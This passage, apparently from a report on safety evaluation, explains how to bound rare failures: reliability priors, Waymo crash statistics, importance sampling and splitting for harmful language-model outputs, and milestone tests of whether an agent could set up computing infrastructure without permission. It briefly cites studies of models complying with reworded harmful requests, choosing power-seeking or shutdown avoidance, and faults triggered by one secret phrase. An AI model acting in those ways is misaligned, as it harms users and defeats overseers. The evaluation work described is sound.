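With θ = 0.9 and n = 10,000, this is 0.1/(0.9 × 2.718 × 10,000), or about one in 245,000. Under the uniform prior, the same 10,000 clean trials give about one in 10,000. Over another 10,000 trials, the chance of at least one failure is at most about 2.6%, compared with about 50% under the uniform prior.

The bound for the next trial depends heavily on θ, however. It rises to one in 27,000 if the assessor can justify only θ = 0.5, and falls to one in 2.7 million if θ = 0.99. A single failure during the test also invalidates the argument, because it proves that the system is not perfect. Developers can fix the fault, but the assessor then needs a new reason to believe that the fixed version is perfect.

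Some of the caution is excessive. The least favourable prior puts all the doubt on a single failure rate near 1/n, the rate that 10,000 trials are worst at exposing, and nobody really believes that. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the results approach those of an ordinary Bayesian assessment as the assessor specifies more of the prior. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, a thesis, suggests ways to reduce the caution but adds that very conservative results can serve as a warning about claims based on looser reasoning.

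### Whether anyone could justify θ for an agent

For reactor protection software, engineers can estimate θ by examining the program itself. The program has a narrow job and a written specification, and engineers can check the code against that specification or prove parts of the code correct. They might still have missed something, or the specification might be wrong, so θ stays below 1.

For a language-model agent, θ = 0.9 would mean being 90% sure that it will never mishandle a request. That confidence is hard to justify, because agents often fail tasks that they have already solved once, as Rabanser and colleagues found, and nobody can check the model's weights against a specification. When software draws tokens at random, the probability of a harmful output is also usually above zero, even if it is tiny. A realistic θ is therefore close to zero, where the formula gives no useful bound.

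The assessor could replace "never fails" with "fails less than once in 100 million requests". This weaker claim allows for a tiny probability of failure, but she would still need a reason to believe it other than failure counts. For today's agents, no such reason is strong enough to support 90% confidence.

The shop has a better chance of justifying θ for the ordinary software around the agent. Suppose a small access-control program lets the agent open only the record of the customer it is serving. The agent cannot leak the whole database unless that program fails. Engineers can inspect a program this small, perhaps even prove it correct, and then test it with 10,000 forbidden requests. If they can defend θ = 0.9, the chance that the next forbidden request gets through is at most about one in 245,000. If the agent makes a forbidden request in one of every 1,000 cases, a leak would occur in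 at most about one case in 245 million, provided its requests resemble those in the test. The calculation does not cover wrong amounts or misuse of the record the agent is allowed to open, so the shop still has to count those failures.

### Driverless cars and the human benchmark

Driverless cars are a real example of this problem, because deaths are rare even though crashes are common enough to count. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show they were safer than human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing a lower rate at 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within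 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires nearly 100 deaths.

Waymo has nearly reached the first of these distances. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from 220.6 million in its March figures. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, up from 94% in its March figures.

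The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, much as the furniture shop reweighted the supplier's results to fit its own requests. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are not detailed enough.

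The human benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because Waymo counts each of its cars that crashes. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

About a third of human injury crashes never reach the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to include them. The corrected human rate is 3.77 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower. Without the correction, it would still be roughly three-quarters lower.

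The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three, against 58 for human drivers. If crashes occur at random at a constant average rate, three observed crashes are compatible with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85% to 99% at 95% confidence. For crashes with any injury, of which there were about 183, the range is 79% to 85%. Neither range allows for errors in the data. The latest count of serious crashes may be a little low, because Waymo uses police reports to confirm them and classes the severity as unknown if a report has not arrived.

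### What critics and outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study used the crash reports that companies file with the US road safety regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each crash. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, 64 Waymo crashes met or possibly met this standard. That rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). These judgments are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo, and it would take many misjudged reports to close a gap that large.

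Quartz reports complaints that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. The institute's study only partly answers the second complaint, because it still relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions. It also warns that the results may not apply to other companies or to cities Waymo has yet to enter.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison. In the institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared driverless and human crashes above a severity threshold. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% among occupied cars. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes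 that set off an airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%. That is good evidence that its cars have fewer violent crashes, but not that a crash is less dangerous for a passenger.

Waymo's comparison omits some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that entered a freeway, tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes freeways. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data do not count an untouched car as part of a crash. Crash statistics also omit dangerous driving that happens to hurt nobody. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* lists more than 20 violations involving school buses in Austin, which led to a software recall in December 2025.

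The average human driver may also be the wrong standard, because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating it does not make a car safe. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) makes the same objection in its headline. The average is a reasonable standard for judging how a city's injuries would change if robotaxis replaced ordinary driving. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver would want a different comparison, but Waymo says there are no public data for it.

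### Deaths, and evidence gathered after release

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it considers its mileage too low to give a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in their 50 million miles. At the fatal crash rate of human drivers there would have been about one, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

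At least one fatal collision has involved a driverless Waymo, in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, according to Humanoid Liability. Waymo's cars therefore cannot complete Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death, whoever caused the collision. With exactly one death, the distance needed to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles rises to about 435 million miles.

The data are encouraging, but the conclusion depends on the choice of benchmark and could change with a single crash. In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles on ordinary roads. If Waymo had exactly one such crash in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on its rate, at 95% confidence, would be about 1.7, below the human rate. With two, the bound would be 2.3, above the human rate.

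Waymo could not have had most of this evidence when it began carrying the public. In 2020, the year it opened its driverless service in Phoenix, its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a driver. At today's benchmarks, it would have needed about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show a lower rate of such crashes than human drivers, and about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show a lower rate of those. The company had to rely on other evidence, including simulation. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

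Waymo now treats its crash record as a check on those earlier safety decisions. Because it expanded gradually, it could use the miles from a small fleet to judge whether a larger one was acceptable, which is the idea behind staged release. The refund shop can test for wrong refund amounts in the same way, because a few hundred real requests would reveal a high error rate at little cost. This approach is less suited to database leaks, because the shop would probably not learn that the rate was too high until a leak had happened.

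## Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

The shop can estimate the risk of a database leak before one happens by staging a situation that might cause one. Suppose a fault in the order software occasionally returns the whole customer list instead of a single record, and the agent might paste that list into its reply. If the fault occurs in one request in 100,000, and the agent leaks the list in at most 1% of those cases, leaks of this kind occur in at most one request in ten million. To establish the 1% limit with 95% confidence, the shop can trigger the fault on purpose in 299 requests and see no leak. Establishing the same overall limit with ordinary requests would take about 30 million runs without a leak.

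### What the shortcut assumes

The calculation multiplies two numbers:

failure rate from a hazard = frequency of the hazard × chance of failure when it occurs.

The shop also needs evidence of how often the fault occurs. If the fault appears ten times in the logs of a million requests, the best estimate is one in 100,000, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.7 in 100,000. If each of the two bounds is wrong up to 5% of the time, at least one of them could be wrong up to 10% of the time. To have 95% confidence in their product, the shop can set each bound at 97.5% confidence. It then needs 368 clean runs, and the bound on leaks rises to about 1.8 in ten million.

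The staged fault also has to resemble the real one. An agent might notice something odd about a list of 200,000 names but not about a list of 20. And the agent must not change how often the fault occurs. If the logs come from clerks who looked up orders by number, and the agent searches by surname, it may trigger the fault far more often.

### Importance sampling

Staging is simple when a hazard is either present or absent. Often, though, the danger depends on a combination of conditions, such as a car's speed, its distance from other cars and the weather. Importance sampling covers this case. The tester draws situations from a distribution q in which dangerous ones are common, instead of the real distribution p, and then corrects for the difference. With n runs, the estimated failure rate is

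(1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here f(x) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The weight w(x) corrects for the exaggeration. If the tester made a situation 500 times as common as it really is, a failure in it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is risky and the agent fails on 10% of the risky ones. The table compares two ways to use 1,000 runs.

| | 990 risky, 10 ordinary | 500 risky, 500 ordinary |
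|---|---|---|
| Weight of a risky request | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Weight of an ordinary request | 99.9 | 2.0 |
| Estimate if no ordinary request fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Estimate if one ordinary request fails | 1 in 10 | 1 in 480 |

Now suppose the agent also fails on one ordinary request in 1,000, which makes its true failure rate about 11 in 10,000. A tester who runs only ten ordinary requests will see none of these failures 99% of the time and report a rate 11 times too low. The other 1% of the time, a single failure with a weight of 99.9 will raise the estimate to one in ten, about 90 times too high. The estimates average out to the true rate, but no single test gives a result close to it.

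The usual way to limit the weights is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the real distribution. If half the runs come from it, no weight can exceed 2. DNV, which certifies ships and industrial systems, calls this a defensive mixture in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. It first uses a statistical model to find the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, then concentrates the remaining runs there. In tests on simulated cruise control and a simulated drone, this gave tighter upper bounds on the failure rate than direct sampling. DNV adds that such a bound holds only if the simulator resembles the real system and the assumed operating conditions are correct.

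### Splitting and tail extrapolation

Some failures develop gradually. For example, when a lorry brakes hard in front of a simulated car, the gap between them might fall below five metres in one run in ten. In a tenth of those runs it falls below four metres, and so on down to zero, so a collision happens in one run in a million.

Splitting, which engineers often use in a form called subset simulation, estimates each of these steps separately. The tester starts 1,000 runs and keeps the 100 or so in which the gap falls below five metres. The program copies those runs from that moment until there are 1,000 again, then continues them with new random events. After six rounds, the tester multiplies the shares:

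P(collision) = P(gap < 5) × P(gap < 4 | gap < 5) × … × P(gap = 0 | gap < 1).

If the copies were independent, these 6,000 runs would give the collision rate with a standard error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need more than 18 million runs for the same precision. Real copies share part of their history, so the saving is smaller. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes an adaptive version in which the program sets the thresholds from the observed scores.

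Tail extrapolation needs fewer runs because the tester doesn't have to observe a collision. In 10,000 direct runs, the gap would fall below four metres about 100 times, below three metres ten times and below two metres once. Each metre closer is ten times rarer, so extending the pattern to a gap of zero gives one collision in a million runs. Extreme value theory partly justifies this, because the largest values in a big sample tend to follow one of three standard patterns. But the sample may be too small to show the pattern, and a separate fault, such as brakes that occasionally fail completely, would not follow it. RoMA's bell curve has the same weakness.

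Both methods need a score that gets worse before the failure happens, such as the gap to the lorry. But an agent that pastes a customer list into a reply may go from a normal run to a leak in one step, so there may be no such score for this kind of failure.

### The University of Michigan's driving test

The University of Michigan has used importance sampling to test a complete driving system. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, and *Part II* gives the results for Autoware, an open-source driving program. Most of the testing took place in a simulated copy of Mcity, the university's test track.

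The first step is a competency test modelled on the human driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For that skill, the researchers used 11,701 real cut-ins to find which distances and relative speeds occur on the road. They sorted these combinations by how hard the tested car would have to brake, left out those where a collision was trivial to avoid or unavoidable, and sampled the riskiest most densely. They ran each of the resulting 36 cases three times. The car fails the skill if it collides in any run.

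Autoware passed six of the 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and it collided with a left-turning car in 56%. It also failed the unprotected left turn, though it collided in only 2.6% of runs. It passed some skills by driving extremely cautiously, and it overreacted to about four in five cut-ins.

The researchers' 95% confidence level for a pass depends on their assumption that a car that avoids a collision in one case would also avoid it in similar cases. Without that assumption, 36 collision-free cases show only that the car crashes in fewer than 8% of cut-ins like those in the test, by the zero-failure formula.

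A second test estimates how often the car would crash in normal traffic, so it needs simulated drivers who crash about as often as real ones. Recordings of ordinary driving contain too few crashes to copy, so the researchers gave each simulated driver a small chance of briefly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles. They then adjusted the chances of different errors until the simulated mix of crashes resembled the real one. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data from 2016 to 2021.

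The researchers had tuned the simulator to real crash frequencies, so this agreement shows that the tuning worked, but not that simulated drivers would respond like real ones to a robot car that stops for no obvious reason. The researchers also had no real data to check the simulator's traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

At three crashes per million miles, nearly all simulated driving would be uneventful, so the test makes dangerous moments more common. For each manoeuvre a nearby vehicle could make, the program multiplies its probability by the chance that it would cause a crash, as in the shop's leak calculation. The program then picks the most threatening vehicle and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the rest of the traffic drives normally. The program cannot predict how the tested car will react, so it estimates the chance of a crash using a model of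 human driving. A poor model would waste runs and make extreme weights more likely.

The Michigan team ran Autoware for about 3,500 laps over 936 hours and estimated that it would crash 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate, so the simulator would have to be badly wrong for Autoware to be as safe as an ordinary driver. The result is less informative about how precisely the method would measure a much safer car. Autoware crashes so often that about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would produce 100 crashes. A car as safe as a human driver would need about 33 million miles, and small errors in the simulated drivers' behaviour could matter far more.

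The researchers also bypassed Autoware's perception software and gave the system the exact positions of everything around the vehicle. The estimate therefore covers Autoware's decisions but not perception errors, which would probably cause additional crashes.

The laps also revealed faults in Autoware. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that another car would run a red light.

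On the physical track, a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving passed all ten test cases, five for each of two skills. Passing five cases is compatible with a collision rate as high as 45%. The Michigan team presents the track tests only as a demonstration that the procedure works with real cars.

### Rare outputs of language models

Language models suit importance sampling because they calculate a probability for each token, and a tester with access to those probabilities can compute the weights exactly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such estimates against known probabilities. They fed random strings of tokens to three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token next. To find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion,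 they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight sources. The estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs.

One group of methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that favoured the chosen token. Another extrapolated from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The best extrapolation method split each activation into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned n samples into n² artificial ones. Both groups beat direct sampling, and importance sampling did best.

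That ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton handled failed searches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu compared the methods without this adjustment, and extrapolation came closest to matching their own method, which applies splitting to the activations. Extrapolation tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. Splitting was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. An approver who worries mainly about missed failures might reasonably prefer extrapolation because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence rather than certification, partly because some activations splitting explores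 may not correspond to any real text.

Later studies estimate the probability of complete answers, which is closer to what an approver needs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most probable answer. In 10,000 random attempts at each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

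To avoid so many attempts, Angell and colleagues altered each model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to estimate the original model's rate. The estimates generally matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct attempts had produced no harmful answer, so it could not confirm estimates far below one in 10,000, and some of the published estimates are as low as five in a trillion. The method also needs the model's weights, which a shop that rents access to a commercial model does not have.

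*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works from the model's text alone. It repeatedly cuts a story off partway, has the model write a new ending, and favours endings with the property under study. The researchers used it to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. The method found texts far rarer than any among four million direct samples. Doubling the length of the search changed some of the estimates by nearly their own size, so they are probably right only to within a factor of ten. The method also needs a score that changes gradually, as readability does.

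*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting while a model is writing. At intervals, the method copies the unfinished texts that seem most likely to turn toxic and drops some of the others. For one story opening, about a million direct samples gave a rate of 1.24 toxic stories per 100,000. One version of the method averaged 1.25 per 100,000 over 40 tests of 14,336 samples each.

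Such close agreement is partly luck, because the direct estimate is based on only about 13 toxic stories. Individual tests were also much less accurate than their average, with a standard deviation of 2.07 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. The method needed about half as many samples as direct sampling for the same precision, a far smaller saving than in the idealised example of the car and the lorry.

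### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use tail extrapolation to predict how dangerous the worst of those later queries will be. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer, and convert it into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

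ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where one query in n has a score of at least ψ. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a larger number.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 would produce a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

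Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the results for larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 10 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The alternative method fits a bell curve to all the scores, much as RoMA does.

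| Forecast | Error using the ten highest scores | Error using a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the worst query produces the harmful answer | 50 | 250 |
| Share of queries above a set level of danger | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 | 320 |

Using only the highest scores clearly helps, but a factor of 50 is a large error when deciding whether to approve an agent. Most individual forecasts were closer than that, and 72% of those for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Forecasts from the ten highest scores were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so they tended to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

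Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether that query would succeed more than half the time.

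The method also worked fairly well for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different instructions for jobs such as sales or medical assistance, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice under any set of instructions, with an average error of five percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where the bad choice was never more likely than not in the initial test, whatever the instructions. However, a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it does with real tools.

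In all these tests, the later queries came from the same source as the initial ones. Real users may ask different questions, and even rewording a request can greatly change the chance of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would comply rose from about one in eight million to 28%. Angell and colleagues could still forecast the worst results for held-out rewrites, but they split the rewrites at random, so the initial test probably included other versions of most of the same requests.

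### Failures that the search cannot produce

All these methods need fewer runs, but they measure only failures that a simulator or a search can produce. The Michigan simulation gave Autoware the position of every pedestrian, so running more laps could not show how often its cameras would miss one.

Liu, Didier and colleagues tested what happens when a search has too narrow a target. They used two importance-sampling methods to search for highly toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate the rate under a broader definition that included milder ones. The true rate was 2.89 in 10,000, but the two methods gave estimates of 1.13 and 1.21, about 60% too low, because their searches had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Splitting had errors of only 1% to 14% because its samples still came from the original model.

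A search can fail even when the tester knows exactly what to look for. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. A search won't find an input that produces a chosen code, even if one exists. The tester can still calculate the probability that a random input produces that code by treating the codes as random. A fault that only one secret phrase triggers would be just as hard to find, but the tester would have no similar reason to treat the agent's failures as random.

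The shop can guard against some of these gaps by also running ordinary requests that aren't meant to provoke a failure. But testing for leaks from causes that nobody has staged is direct testing again, so it would take millions of clean runs.

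## Long tasks, many copies and failures that occur together

An approver usually sets a limit on failures per task, but a deployment may involve millions of tasks. If an agent fails on one task in 10,000 and handles a million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. A test of 30,000 trials without a failure puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 10,000, at 95% confidence, so the result is compatible with anything from no failures a day to about 100.

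The refund shop's limit for database leaks is one in a million requests. At 200 requests a day, the shop handles 73,000 a year. An agent exactly at the limit would have about a 7% chance of leaking the database at least once in a year (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^73,000). The owner might accept that risk. But if the supplier sells the same agent to 1,000 shops of this size, there would be about 73 leaks a year on average, which a regulator might consider too many.

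The 7% depends on whether the leaks are independent, but the average of 73 does not. If leaks tend to occur together, fewer years will have any, and the years that do will have more of them.

### Milestones and what a failed attempt erases

Some harms require an agent to complete a long series of steps. For example, a developer may want to know whether an agent could set up its own computing infrastructure without permission. In this case the approver wants to rule out success, so a clean record is one in which the agent never succeeds.

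Because complete successes are rare, testers divide such a task into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared state just before each milestone and see whether it gets past. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* calculates what a clean record in these tests shows about an agent that keeps trying. It counts each try at a single milestone as an attempt, rather than each run through the whole task.

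How much failures hinder a long task depends on how much progress each one erases. Suppose a task has four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it has to pass all four in a row, but if it keeps its completed milestones, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them.

The paper's main example uses published results for Google's Gemini 1.0 models. The agent has failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones, and the tester wants 97.5% confidence that the risk of completing the task is below 1%. An agent that passes each milestone with probability p fails 40 attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^40. That probability falls to 2.5% when p is about 8.8%, so the tester has to allow for a p that high. The agent's chances could differ between milestones, but their product is largest when they are equal.

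If every failure restarts the task, a series of 169 attempts contains 166 places where four successes in a row could begin. The chance of four successes starting at any one place is at most 0.088^4, or about six in 100,000. Adding the 166 chances gives just under 1%, so the record covers at least 169 attempts. A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the number to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record covers only ten attempts. Completing the task takes four successes. An agent with an 8.8% chance at each milestone has a 0.8% chance of at least four successes in ten attempts and a 1.2% chance in 11. Over 100 attempts, its chance of completing the task is about 98%. If each failure restarted the task, that chance would be at most 0.6%.

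More testing also helps much less when the agent keeps its progress. The table shows how many attempts a test record with no failures covers at the same confidence and 1% risk.

| Clean attempts at each milestone | Attempts covered if failure restarts the task | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Doubling the number of tests roughly halves the highest p the tester has to allow for, which cuts the chance of four successes in a row by a factor of nearly 16. But an agent that keeps its progress after a failed attempt needs only about twice as many attempts to make up for the lower p.

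Many tasks have checkpoints that save some progress, so they fall between these two cases. An agent that can store files, passwords or notes between attempts is probably closer to the case where progress is kept. If the approver does not know what a failure erases, the safe choice is the smaller number.

### Conditions that the milestone test does not check

The calculation is valid only if the agent must pass every milestone in order, and if its chance of passing a milestone in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. An agent that learns from its failed attempts could break the second condition.

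Applying the test results to deployment assumes that they carry over (a transport assumption), and the test does not check this. Testers prepare the starting states themselves, and an agent that reaches a milestone on its own may be in a better position than one that starts from a prepared state. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites earlier research that found milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

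An estimate of the agent's chance of completing a long task can be wrong even if its average chance of passing each milestone is the same in deployment as in testing. Suppose a company's access controls are down on one day in ten, and the agent passes every milestone on those days and none on the others. In tests on separate days, it would pass each milestone about 10% of the time. For a task with two milestones, a tester would multiply the two chances and estimate a 1% chance of passing both. If the agent attempts both on the same day, the true chance is 10%, because the outage that lets it past one milestone also lets it past the other.

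### How much a clustered test is worth

A shared cause can also make an ordinary test look larger than it is. Suppose the refund agent's supplier writes 30 requests and has a program reword each in ten ways. The supplier now has 300 requests, but an agent that mishandles one version will often mishandle the others.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the result on one version reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if all ten versions always succeed or fail together. With n trials in groups of m, the effective sample size is

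n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The denominator, called the design effect, is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimated failure rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models (2026)* traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who wrote about surveys in 1965. The number of failures in a group of m independent trials has m times the variance of a single result. Correlation adds m(m − 1)ρ times the variance of a single result, because each of the m results varies with the m − 1 others. Dividing the total by the variance for independent trials gives 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

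With ρ = 0.5, the supplier's 300 trials have a design effect of 5.5 and are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. If none of them failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 5.5%, instead of the 1% for 300 independent trials.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this correction to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers, often with prompts built from a small number of templates. Kaur warns that it is only a first approximation, because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of a clean record, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each group of prompts its own failure rate. Under such a model, the bound for the supplier's test is about 3.4%. That is lower than 5.5%, but still more than three times the 1% the supplier would like to claim.

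If all 300 trials succeed, the supplier cannot use them to estimate ρ, because results that are identical within and between groups don't show how strongly failures cluster. The supplier could instead estimate ρ from an earlier version of the agent that sometimes failed, or avoid needing ρ by writing 300 unrelated requests.

Measured correlations vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ (2026)* tests whether models can recommend industrial repairs, using about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Results on questions from the same rule had an average correlation of about 0.9, so roughly 5,000 questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. For a model that scored 75%, accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

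*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation (2026)* found a smaller effect of clustering in most of its comparisons, which measured score differences between models on MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subjects. The median design effect for nine pairs of models was 1.88, but two pairs had design effects of 6.7 and 31.5. The median correlation was only 0.001, but even that can matter in a group of about 859 questions, because the formula multiplies the correlation by 858.

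Some tests draw on too few sources for anyone to measure the clustering properly. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems (2026)* describes benchmarks that take most of their problems from two to ten sources. If each category of problem comes from a single source, evaluators cannot tell from the results how much performance would change with another source.

Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives several reasons for this. For example, a failure may corrupt a program's memory and cause more failures, or a self-driving car may enter a storm in which it makes one mistake after another. In some of the paper's scenarios, a record without failures gives an assessor less confidence than a record with a few, because a long run of successes may only mean that the system has not yet encountered conditions that make it fail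 repeatedly. An isolated failure followed by successes is some evidence that failures do not come in bursts.

### A thousand operators and a thousand copies

Suppose a company employs 1,000 people who each independently mishandle 1% of unusual requests. If all of them receive the same unusual request on the same morning, about ten will get it wrong. The chance that 50 or more do is negligible.

Now suppose the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of one model that also mishandles 1% of unusual requests, and that the copies always respond alike. All 1,000 copies then mishandle the same 1% of unusual requests and handle the rest correctly. The average is still ten failures per request, but a company with enough staff to correct ten errors a day would be overwhelmed by 1,000 in one day.

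Real copies are less uniform than this, because their outputs vary randomly and they handle different cases. But even a weak correlation between their failures matters in a large group. If 1,000 operators fail independently, the number of failures has a standard deviation of about three. A correlation of 0.01 between any two operators' failures raises it to about ten.

Copies of a model have the same weights, so if one gets a request wrong, the others are likely to as well. People's mistakes can also be related, since they may have had the same training or follow the same faulty manual, but they have less in common than copies do. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications (2025)* measured how much a model's repeated judgements overlap by having models judge each item ten times. The ten judgements carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent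 ones, depending on the model and the instructions. For the most correlated model, doubling the number of judgements to 20 raised the figure only from 1.116 to 1.123.

Copies that work for one company usually also have the same instructions, so one ambiguous line about gift cards can affect every case that involves a gift card. A common trigger can cause the same problem in all the copies at once. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems (2025)* calls this monoculture collapse and warns that agreement between the copies can make a shared error look reliable.

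### When whole fleets of robotaxis stopped

On December 20, 2025, a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco exposed Waymo's cars to a common trigger for failure. Waymo reported to California's regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

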